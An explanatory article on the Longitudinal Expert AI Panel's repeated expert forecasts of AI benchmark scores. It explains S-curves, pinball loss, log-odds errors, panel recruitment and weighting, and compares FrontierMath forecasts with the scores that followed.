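# Expert panels that forecast AI benchmark scores repeatedly, 2025 to 2026

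## Benchmarks, forecasts and what it means to underestimate progress

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and outside testers score AI models to track progress. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Benchmarks are good subjects for forecasting because people who disagree about most other things in AI can look up the same score. Some researchers therefore ask experts to predict future scores, and a few survey the same experts repeatedly. The main project of this kind is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025.

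Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament expected too little AI progress. Comparing the newer panels' forecasts with the actual scores can mostly show whether their members also expect too little, and whether forecasting repeatedly corrects this. But a miss of ten percentage points can be trivial or enormous, depending on how far along its progress curve the benchmark was, and a group's forecast can change without any member changing their mind.

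### Why scores follow an S-curve

Scores on a typical benchmark crawl along near the bottom, climb steeply, then flatten near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one simple formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

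A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a plainer account from the group behind the paper, compares C to a chess player's rating and D to the rating of a chess puzzle. The curve is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do nearly all of them.

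A benchmark score can rise unevenly even when models improve by the same amount every month. For example, a benchmark might have a slope of 1, with the best model starting 3 units short of its difficulty and the best models gaining half a unit a month. The score would start at 5% and reach 12% after two months. It would then rise from 38% to 62% between the fifth and seventh months, and reach 95% after a year.

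Real curves are messier. A four-option multiple-choice test starts near 25%, the score from guessing, and errors in the answer key can keep the top score below 100%. The S can also be lopsided, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a symmetrical S, a lopsided S and a straight line to each benchmark, then keeps whichever fits best. The assumption of steady improvement has held up rather well, though. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. For scale, Epoch AI set the index so that 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and GPT-5, from August 2025.

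Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from low to nearly perfect in about a year. GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in October 2025, solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on a revised version of the test. By 12 September 2026 Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

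Benchmark design helps produce this pattern. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends designing new benchmarks so that the best models initially score 0.1 to 10%, because a test on which they already score 80% leaves little room for improvement. New benchmarks therefore tend to start on the flat early part of the curve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero.

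Forecasters have very little to extrapolate from when a benchmark's scores are all zero. Ho and colleagues had the same problem with their formula. Their difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks, and probably too high, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. People who extend a flat line will also expect too little progress. In the steep middle of the curve, a straight-line forecast soon overshoots the actual scores.

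*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models and their scores approach its observed ceiling. Others call a benchmark saturated once scores reach 90%. Of the 60 benchmarks the paper examined, 29 had high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Under either definition, saturation limits how much a panel can underestimate a score. A panel that predicts 95%, for example, cannot be more than five points too low.

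### Asking new people or the same people

A one-off survey records what a group of people thought on one occasion. In a repeated cross-section, different people answer the same question at different dates, whereas a panel surveys the same people each time. The best-known repeated cross-section in this field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts (2024) describes as a large survey of AI researchers that ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

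Suppose five experts forecast scores of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% on a benchmark, and a year later the median forecast has risen from 40 to 50%. In a repeated cross-section, two explanations fit equally well: experts raised their forecasts, or the second sample happened to contain more optimists. A panel lets researchers compare each person's forecasts over time. They might find that the two lowest forecasters stopped answering while the other three repeated their forecasts of 40, 50 and 60%, which raised the median by ten points although nobody changed their forecast. A comparison of matched respondents, the people who answered the same question in both waves, gives the correct change of zero. A panel can also show individual changes that leave the median the same, as when one member goes from 20 to 60% and another goes from 60 to 20%.

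In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call LEAP the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. They know of only two earlier studies that compared some respondents' answers with those they had given in a previous survey.

Panels are subject to attrition, the loss of members from one wave to the next, which can leave matched respondents who differ from the people who left. They are also subject to panel conditioning, in which having answered before changes people's answers. For example, someone who once wrote down a forecast for FrontierMath may follow news about it more closely than a colleague who never did. A fresh sample avoids conditioning, so asking the same question of both a panel and a cross-section would be better than using either alone. A panel can reveal changes of mind only when it repeats a question. Forecasting Research Institute's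 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that LEAP first did this in its eighth wave.

### Quantile forecasts and pinball loss

For a quantity such as a benchmark score, LEAP usually asks for three numbers, called quantile forecasts. A forecaster who answers 20%, 30% and 45% thinks the score has a 25% chance of falling below 20%, a 50% chance of falling below 30% and a 75% chance of falling below 45%. The middle number is the forecaster's median.

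A plain "best guess" would be quicker to collect, but people mean different things by it. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that this ambiguity can make a better-informed forecaster score worse. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters: a statistician who knows the process behind the price and reports its true mean, an optimist who always predicts 5 and a pessimist who always predicts 0.05. The pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, because forecasting the median minimizes that error, and in such skewed data the median is well below the mean. The optimist has the smallest error when it is measured relative to the forecast. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either which quantity to report or how they will be scored.

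For quantiles the matching score is the pinball loss. As *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) sets it out, with τ for the stated chance, q for the forecast and y for the outcome:

- loss = τ × (y − q) if the outcome is at or above the forecast
- loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below it

Lower is better. Suppose that the benchmark score in the example comes out at 60%:

| Quantile | Forecast | Outcome minus forecast | Weight | Loss |
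|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 0.50 | 15 |
| 75% | 45 | 15 | 0.75 | 11.25 |

The losses add up to 36.25 points. A second forecaster with the same median but a wider range, say 15, 30 and 60%, would lose only 26.25. If the score had been 30%, the wider range would have done worse, losing 11.25 points against 6.25. In this example, too narrow a range adds more loss when the median is wrong (10 points) than too wide a range does when the median is right (5 points).

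The uneven weights also reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster's true 25% quantile is 20, but they report 21. If the outcome is higher, which they think has a 75% chance, the change lowers their penalty by 0.25 points. If it is lower, the change raises their penalty by 0.75 points. Three quarters of 0.25 equals one quarter of 0.75, so the change gains nothing on average, and a larger one makes the expected penalty worse. Murphy and colleagues score LEAP's quantile forecasts this way. They caution that if most of the prize money goes to the top few, a forecaster may do better by gambling on an extreme answer.

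### Signed error in points and in log-odds

Pinball loss measures how good a forecast was, but not whether it was too low or too high. The signed error, which is the outcome minus the median forecast, shows the direction. In the example it is 60 − 30, or +30 percentage points, and a positive value means that the forecaster underestimated progress. A group's median forecast is the median of its members' median forecasts.

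Whether a forecast was too high or too low can depend on how researchers determine the true answer, a step known as resolution. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test software and 99.9% with a different setup, according to an October 2026 report by the news site EconoTimes. A forecast of 80% would have been 17 points too high by the first score and 20 points too low by the second. Researchers therefore need to write criteria in advance that specify which score counts.

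Percentage points have another weakness, which follows from the S-curve. Going from 2 to 4% and going from 10 to 18% both roughly double the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, but the first looks like almost nothing and the second looks like real progress. The log-odds of a score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), rises by 0.71 in the first case (from −3.89 to −3.18) and by 0.68 in the second (from −2.20 to −1.52). In the formula of Ho and colleagues, the log-odds of a score is exactly α(C − D), so on any one benchmark equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in capability.

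The choice of scale can change which forecaster looks more accurate. If one forecaster predicts 3%, another predicts 20%, and the outcome is 10%, the first is closer in percentage points (an error of +7 against −10), but the second is closer in log-odds (−0.81 against +1.28).

Measuring errors in log-odds instead of percentage points can change whether a panel seems to have overestimated or underestimated progress. If a panel predicts 3% on a new benchmark and the score is 10%, then predicts 60% on an older one and the score is 45%, its average error (actual minus predicted) is −4 points, so it seems to have overestimated progress. In log-odds, the errors are +1.28 and −0.61, which average +0.34, so the panel seems to have underestimated progress.

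Log-odds is a better scale than percentage points for comparing forecast errors at different score levels, but it is hardly a true scale of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of a mathematics test: going from a 50% chance of outscoring someone to 73% and then 88% is two equal steps in log-odds, but not two equal gains in mathematical ability. Slopes also differ between benchmarks, so the same surprise in capability produces a larger log-odds error on a steeper test. Near the ends, small changes in score become large changes in log-odds. The step from 99 to 99.9% is larger than the step from 10 to 50%, and a score of exactly 0 or 100% has no finite value. The error on a single question has the same sign on both scales, so a count of positive and negative errors is the same on either.

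### One miss and a habit of missing

A single large positive error is weak evidence of systematic underestimation, which means consistently positive errors across many questions. The forecaster who gave 45% as the 75% quantile expected a higher score one time in four, and an outcome of 60% may have been one of those times. Unbiased forecasters should see about half of outcomes land above their median forecasts, and ten out of ten would land there by luck only about once in a thousand tries.

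That calculation wrongly assumes that the ten questions are independent. They resolve on the same wave of models, and a stronger model tends to do better on mathematics, programming and most other things at once. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order), and 0.68 for benchmarks in different subject areas. The wide range of release dates among the models raises these correlations. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds that scores tend to move together, with a single underlying dimension accounting for about half of the variation.

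The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, shows how one mistake can make many forecasts too low. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Anyone who expected the slower pace in the summer of 2024 would have been too low on many benchmarks a year later. Because such errors are correlated, they are much weaker evidence of a habit of underestimating progress than the same number of independent errors would be. If the errors on ten questions had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, a figure chosen only for illustration, their average would be as noisy as the average of fewer than two independent errors. Three questions that resolve in different years, on different generations of models, could therefore be better evidence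 of a habit than ten that resolve in the same December.

Spreading questions over subjects helps somewhat, because models do not improve evenly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index, against 164 for its rival Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 164 to 167 in software engineering. A panel could therefore underestimate the same release in one field and overestimate it in the other.

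## How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is recruited, paid and questioned

Most earlier surveys of AI experts went to people who had published at the main machine-learning conferences. LEAP's organizers wanted the experts policymakers were most likely to consult, so they also recruited economists, company staff and think-tank researchers. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also had 60 superforecasters, people selected for very high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

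### Where the members came from

For computer science, Murphy and colleagues started with the 200 most-cited authors on AI in OpenAlex, a database of research papers. That list favors researchers with long careers, so they added 100 highly cited researchers who had first published within the past 12 years, and the lead authors of the papers that reviewers rated highest at two leading conferences. For economics, they started with authors of highly cited papers on AI, technology and growth, and members of a standing panel of prominent American economists.

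The industry list combined core contributors to recent models from about 20 leading AI labs with randomly chosen technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, the organizers found 62 think tanks, or AI programs within them, and tried to pick five researchers at random from each.

These lists produced too few respondents, so the organizers added more people, including top-ranked computer science professors and people who had spoken at or attended conferences on the economics of AI. They also let invitees recommend colleagues, asking each for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

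Even so, about 93% of the people on the extended lists never completed a survey:

| Group | First list | Extended list | Completed a survey | Share of extended list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The table accounts for 280 of the 339 experts. The other 59 were presumably recommended or added in some other way. The table's groups also differ slightly from the panel's final groups, which are based on current employer, so a much-cited academic who has moved to an AI lab counts as industry.

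The organizers invited 67 superforecasters and 60 took part, whereas only one in fourteen of the invited experts agreed to. The panel therefore represents the invited superforecasters better than the invited experts. Most of the superforecasters had qualified for the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The others had done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

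Most of the public members had taken part in the Institute's earlier studies, and the organizers chose people who had put a lot of effort into them. They later recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without education beyond high school, because too few had responded. To see whether careless answers were distorting the public's forecasts, Murphy and colleagues split 832 of these members into two halves by their accuracy on 24 earlier questions. The two halves did not differ significantly on 50% of 68 AI forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%, so carelessness probably isn't shifting the public's forecasts much in either direction.

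Some members have inside information about the questions. Twenty of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the policy group includes staff of Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark. Several members skip the questions on which they have such information.

### What a survey asks of them

Each wave has five or six questions, and the organizers tell members to expect 30 to 40 minutes of work. In the first three waves the median expert took 44 minutes, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The true times are probably longer, because the clock stops when someone leaves the survey page, even to look something up.

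Each question comes with background information, any past data, and the criteria for deciding the answer. On many questions, members see the past values on a chart and can drag their forecasts into place or type them in. Members then explain their reasoning. The average expert wrote 92 words per question, and the three waves produced 1.7 million words in all, most of them from the public.

Background data saves members time, but it also gives everyone the same starting point. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the forecasts less independent, which weakens the benefit of combining many of them. Another risk is that the data may later be revised. For a question on how much of Americans' working time involves generative AI, members saw a figure of 2% from an early version of a study. The later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast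 for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the figure members saw but only about four times the later midpoint. It is not known whether members would have given a higher forecast if they had seen 4.1%.

The past data for a benchmark is usually its record of best scores. FrontierMath's best score was 19% when the panel first saw it, and the organizers raised any lower forecast to 19% because a best score cannot fall. They also discarded forecasts whose quantiles were in the wrong order, such as a 25% quantile above the median. Together these checks changed or removed fewer than 1% of forecasts. The organizers also removed two experts and 35 members of the public who averaged both under 15 minutes per survey and under ten words per explanation.

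Writing the criteria in advance settles most arguments about outcomes. In Wave 9, panelists predicted when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the question stayed open because both models were already public.

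Forecasters still interpret some questions differently. The organizers dropped a question on AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. Another question asked when AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), people with high forecasts tended to read those words more broadly than people with low forecasts. Some of their apparent disagreement about AI therefore came from how they read the question. This should be less of a problem for benchmark questions.

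### Pay and prizes

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, or $166.67 per survey. At the median time of 44 minutes, that is about $227 an hour. Superforecasters receive half as much per survey and spend twice as long on it, so they earn about $56 an hour. Members of the public get $8 a survey.

Everyone can also win prizes for accuracy, which most earlier surveys of AI experts did not offer. The organizers score quantile forecasts by pinball loss and probabilities by the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. Because some questions are harder than others, the organizers put the scores on a common scale before combining them. Someone who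 joins late can win in proportion to the questions they answer, and answering an extra question never reduces their chances.

People and language models together judge members' explanations, and the best ones win separate prizes. The Institute keeps the judging criteria secret so that members cannot tailor their explanations to them.

Accuracy prizes can motivate people only if the answer arrives reasonably soon. The organizers have committed to only "at least three years" of surveys, so a forecast of a benchmark score at the end of 2026 can earn money while the project is still running, but a forecast for 2040 cannot. The incentives therefore best suit short-range questions, including most of the benchmark questions that can be checked so far.

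### Weighting the answers

The experts who responded differed from those invited in two noticeable ways. Among respondents, 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of invitees. Both figures are upper bounds, because the definition of a tie is deliberately broad and includes anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has received funding linked to the movement. Respondents were also less likely to work at top AI labs, with 8% doing so compared with 18% of invitees.

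Murphy and colleagues correct for such differences by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking gives each respondent a weight, then adjusts the weights for one trait at a time until the weighted sample matches the target on every trait.

In a hypothetical sample of 100 experts with LEAP's imbalances, 28 have ties to Effective Altruism, 8 work at top labs, and 4 (a number invented for this example) are in both groups. The targets are 14% for experts with ties to Effective Altruism and 18% for those at top labs.

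1. Start with Effective Altruism. Each of the 28 people with ties gets a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, and each of the other 72 gets 86/72, or about 1.19. Ties now make up 14% of the weighted sample, but lab staff make up only 6.8%.
2. Adjust for labs. Multiply the weights of lab staff by 18/6.8, or about 2.66, and everyone else's by about 0.88. Lab staff now make up 18%, but the share with ties has risen to 15.9%.
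3. Repeat both steps. The shares are now 14.1 and 18.0%, and further rounds bring them as close to the targets as anyone could want.

The final weights are:

| Respondents | Number | Weight per person | Share of weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, top lab | 4 | 1.19 | 4.8% |
| Ties, works elsewhere | 24 | 0.38 | 9.2% |
| No ties, top lab | 4 | 3.31 | 13.2% |
| No ties, works elsewhere | 68 | 1.07 | 72.8% |

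LEAP does this with more traits: experience, age, gender, continent and education, as well as the two above. It also gives each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight, although policy researchers made up 34% of respondents and industry staff made up 36% of the original lists. LEAP's "median expert" is therefore the median after the four professions are weighted equally. In practice this weighting has little effect, because the four groups gave similar forecasts.

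Across questions, the median difference between weighted and unweighted expert forecasts was zero. The largest was 0.38 standard deviations, or 7.6 percentage points on a question where experts' forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 points. Small shifts are roughly what one should expect, because if lab staff forecast benchmark scores 20 points higher than everyone else, raising their share from 8% to 18% would raise the average forecast by only 2 points.

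But a small effect does not prove the sample is unbiased. Raking corrects for bias only if the lab employees who answered think like those who did not. People willing to spend an evening a month forecasting AI may take its progress more seriously than colleagues of the same age at the same lab, and no trait on the list captures that. Murphy and colleagues concede that their traits might miss some of the variation in opinion. Weighting can also give too much influence to the unusual views of a few people. In the example, the four lab employees without ties count as 13. These problems are tolerable when comparing the panel's forecasts with actual scores, since the forecasts are still experts' predictions even if the panel is unrepresentative. They matter more for claims about what AI experts in general believe.

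### Who stayed

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between Waves 1 and 2, then by 4% between Waves 2 and 3. The second drop ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy researchers.

The first figure is hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's own count of 277 experts in Wave 2. If 277 people remained after a 23% fall, about 360 must have completed Wave 1, which is more than the 339 who completed any of the first three waves. If Wave 1 had at most 339 experts, the fall was at most 18%. Perhaps the two figures use different rules for counting excluded participants.

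The Forecasting Research Institute counts 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, which took place about nine months later, in April and May 2026. At most 399 people in those groups (339 experts and 60 superforecasters) could have completed Wave 1, so about two-thirds or more were still answering. That is good retention for a monthly survey of busy people, though the people who stay may be the ones who follow AI most closely.

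The organizers planned from the start to repeat some questions once a year, beginning in the second year, and to ask others only once, for instance when a new model or benchmark attracts interest. Wave 8 contained the first repeat, a question about AI's impact on society. As questions resolve, members will also see how accurate they were and how they compare with others. This feedback should help them, but it will make any improvement in their forecasts harder to explain, because practice or more news about AI could also be the cause. The organizers also want to fix flawed questions before asking them again, which will make the new answers harder to compare with the old ones.

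### When the panel supplies the answer

LEAP resolves benchmark questions using published scores. Many other questions about AI have no published answer, so the organizers use outside data or independent research where they can. Otherwise, on the resolution date, they ask the panel for a "nowcast", its best estimate of the true value at that moment, and treat the result as the answer.

Other questions are about the panel's own opinions. In Wave 2, members forecast what share of LEAP's experts will agree, at the end of 2030, that various weaknesses, including giving plausible but false information, are serious limitations of the best AI systems. The organizers may also score some future questions by comparing members' forecasts with one another rather than with an outside answer, though they did not do so in the first three waves.

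Panel opinion is a reasonable fallback, but the answer then depends on who is still on the panel. If skeptics leave before 2030, the share of members who see rapid progress will rise even if the technology is the same. A forecaster in 2025 therefore had to predict the state of AI, how experts would interpret it and which experts would still be answering.

This kind of question led to LEAP's main public dispute. Wave 1 described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario.

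In November 2025, critics on the EA Forum, a discussion site for Effective Altruism, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, forum user titotal argues that even a perfectly rational forecaster would give different answers when asked for a share of votes and when asked for a probability.

Two experts can both answer 23% while disagreeing about how likely it is that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Suppose the first is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. This expert sees no chance of a majority choosing it. The second thinks there is a 20% chance of progress so fast that 95% of the panel will choose it, and that otherwise 5% will. This expert sees a 20% chance of a majority, but the average share they expect is also 23% (0.2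 × 95 + 0.8 × 5).

The critics also objected that a scenario can be the best match of the three without happening. A world could fall well short of the rapid scenario and still be closer to it than to the moderate one.

The Institute accepted the criticism and changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question, but it doesn't fix any errors in the answers. titotal thinks respondents probably misread the question, in which case the 23% averages some people's estimates of the vote share with other people's probabilities for the scenario. In a forum reply, the Institute said that even some of its own people found the scenario questions much less compelling than the rest of the survey.

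A Wave 8 question served a similar purpose in a clearer format. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that can outdo strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at an affordable cost. The panel's opinion still decides the outcome, but a majority either agrees or does not, so the forecast is a probability.

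The Institute's summaries have also drawn criticism. Its blog post on Wave 5 called superforecasters the most "bullish" group about AI's progress in forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the post omitted a passage from the full report in which many forecasters doubted that the milestone would mean much. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the passages it quotes from both texts support the complaint. Neither dispute affects the benchmark forecasts.

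### The first ten waves

LEAP asked about benchmarks in at least four of its first ten waves. Wave 1 covered FrontierMath, Wave 4 a programming test, Wave 5 a test of forecasting skill, and Wave 8 a measure of how long a software task AI can complete. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the programming test. The latest wave with published results appears to be Wave 10, the subject of Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

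| Wave | Survey dates | Theme | Benchmark question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June to August 2025 | Overall AI progress | FrontierMath |
| 2 | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | Science and medicine | None |
| 3 | Autumn 2025 | Adoption and social impact | None confirmed |
| 4 | 20 November to 20 December 2025 | AI research and development | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) |
| 5 | Results published 23 February 2026 | Security and geopolitics | ForecastBench |
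| 6 | Early 2026 | Economic effects | None confirmed |
| 7 | Early 2026 | Robotics | None confirmed |
| 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | AI timelines | METR's time horizon |
| 9 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | Major risks | None confirmed |
| 10 | 16 June to 7 July 2026 | Benefits | None confirmed |

The themes of Waves 5 to 7 are certain, but their order is inferred from the order in which the Institute lists them. A wave marked "None confirmed" may still have included a benchmark question, because the Institute's posts cover only the highlights of the full survey.

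At its earlier pace, the panel would have reached about Wave 14 by early December 2026, but no results from Wave 11 or later seem to be public. The table lists four different benchmarks, so there is no sign that LEAP had asked its members about the same benchmark twice by July 2026.

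## Mathematics and programming: the panel's 2025 forecasts and the scores that followed

In 2025 LEAP asked its members how well AI would do on FrontierMath (Wave 1) and on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Wave 4). It also asked whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem (Wave 2), which isn't a benchmark question but involves the same beliefs about AI's mathematical ability. AI has since progressed faster than the median expert forecast on all three questions. But only one of the forecast dates has passed, and the answers depend heavily on the rules for resolving the questions.

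### FrontierMath: forecasts from a baseline of 19%

Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath originally held 300 problems, nearly all unpublished. About a quarter are at the level of a strong undergraduate or a mathematical olympiad, half need serious graduate training, and the rest need an expert in the right specialty. The answers tend to be large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing almost never works.

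Members forecast the highest score that any AI model would achieve by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Murphy and colleagues showed them a record of 19%, which OpenAI's o4-mini held in April 2025. They also showed a weaker model's scores by tier, from 16% on the easiest to 6% on the hardest. The question names Epoch AI as the source of the answer and excludes the much harder Tier 4. These were the median forecasts, with each group's median 25% and 75% quantiles in brackets:

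| Group | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% (23–41) | 55% (38–70) | 75% (52–93) |
| Public | 27% (20–35) | 38% (28–50) | 50% (36–65) |

Superforecasters gave forecasts similar to the experts'. The experts disagreed more about later dates. The middle half of their median forecasts ranged from 27% to 38% for the end of 2025 and from 60% to 90% for the end of 2030. About 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030.

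Members with high forecasts often reasoned from progress on older benchmarks. One pointed out that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. Others noted that reasoning models were new and improving quickly, and that mathematics suits their training because a computer can check the answers and reward the right ones. Members with low forecasts worried that there was too little good training data, or that AI labs would lose interest in a benchmark with no obvious commercial value. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics.

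Both low and high forecasters appealed to the S-curve. Low forecasters commonly thought that the fastest progress was over and scores would soon level off, while one high forecaster expected gains to speed up as scores approached 50%. If the S-curve is symmetrical, the high forecaster is right, because progress is fastest at 50% and the record was well below that, at 19%.

The record also understated what existing models could do. One member suggested that o3 or o4-mini might already score well over 30% with enough computing power. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) partly supports this, since o4-mini solved 33% of the problems at least once in 20 attempts. By October 2025, the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 165 of the 290 private problems (57%), more than the median expert expected a single model to score by the end of 2027.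 Solving a problem once in many tries is much easier than solving it reliably, but these results meant that models could beat the forecast just by becoming more consistent.

### The end of 2025: too low, but not by much

The record rose to 29% in August 2025 and was still there, close to the median expert's forecast of 31%, when Murphy and colleagues published the forecasts on 10 November. It ended the year at 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, almost exactly what the median participant in a separate AI Digest survey had expected. The record depends somewhat on which runs count, since Epoch AI measured 25% for GPT-5 under its usual limit on the length of a model's work and 29% under a limit ten times higher.

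The median expert's forecast was 9.7 percentage points too low, or 0.42 in log-odds. The median public forecast was 13.7 points too low, or 0.62 in log-odds. From the 19% baseline, the median expert expected about 60% of the rise in log-odds that occurred, and the median member of the public expected a little over 40%.

The experts modestly underestimated this score. Their median 75% quantile was 41.3%, so the typical expert gave slightly more than a one-in-four chance to a score this high. The public's median 75% quantile was only 35%. Scored as a single forecast, the experts' three median quantiles would have had a pinball loss of 9.4 points, compared with 16.3 for the public's.

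### 94%, but on a corrected test

The larger misses concern dates that have not yet arrived. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By September the record was 94%, as Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports. Todd is a member of the panel. If 94% were the final answer, the errors would be:

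| Forecast for | Median expert | Error in points | Error in log-odds | Median member of the public | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 55% | +39 | +2.55 | 38% | +56 | +3.24 |
| End of 2030 | 75% | +19 | +1.65 | 50% | +44 | +2.75 |

The experts' error for the end of 2027 is four times as large as their error for 2025 in points, and six times as large in log-odds. A score of 94% is above their median 75% quantile for both the end of 2027 (70%) and the end of 2030 (93%). The typical expert therefore gave less than a one-in-four chance of a score that high by the end of 2030, and it arrived more than four years before that date.

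Greater consistency alone probably can't explain a rise this large. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times, and each doubling of attempts added fewer new solutions. Going from one attempt to two added 5.4 points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI guessed that the models of the time would solve less than 70% of the problems even with unlimited attempts. A model that scores 94% must therefore solve many problems that no earlier model could, unless the test has become easier.

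On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that fixed errors in 42% of the problems, including Tier 4. When it launched the benchmark, it had estimated that 7% of problems were faulty. In Tiers 1 to 3 it corrected 123 problems and removed five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A model can lose a point for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so scores from before and after the June release are not strictly comparable. The 94% is presumably a score on the new version.

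LEAP's question, however, is about the problems as they stood in April 2025. If Epoch AI changes them, the Institute will commission a test of the leading models on the original set. If that is impossible, it will settle the answer with at least three outside experts. In the worst case, answers to all 128 faulty problems would be marked wrong, and a perfect model would score only 57% (172 of 300). The median expert's forecast of 55% for the end of 2027 would then be just below that maximum, and the forecast of 75% for the end of 2030 would be above it.

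That worst case is very unlikely. By October 2025, models had together solved 57% of the old problems, while the best single run had solved 29%. If every faulty problem were unsolvable, those models would have had to solve nearly all the sound ones, which is hard to believe. The answer for 2027 will therefore probably be well above 55%, though it may be below 94%.

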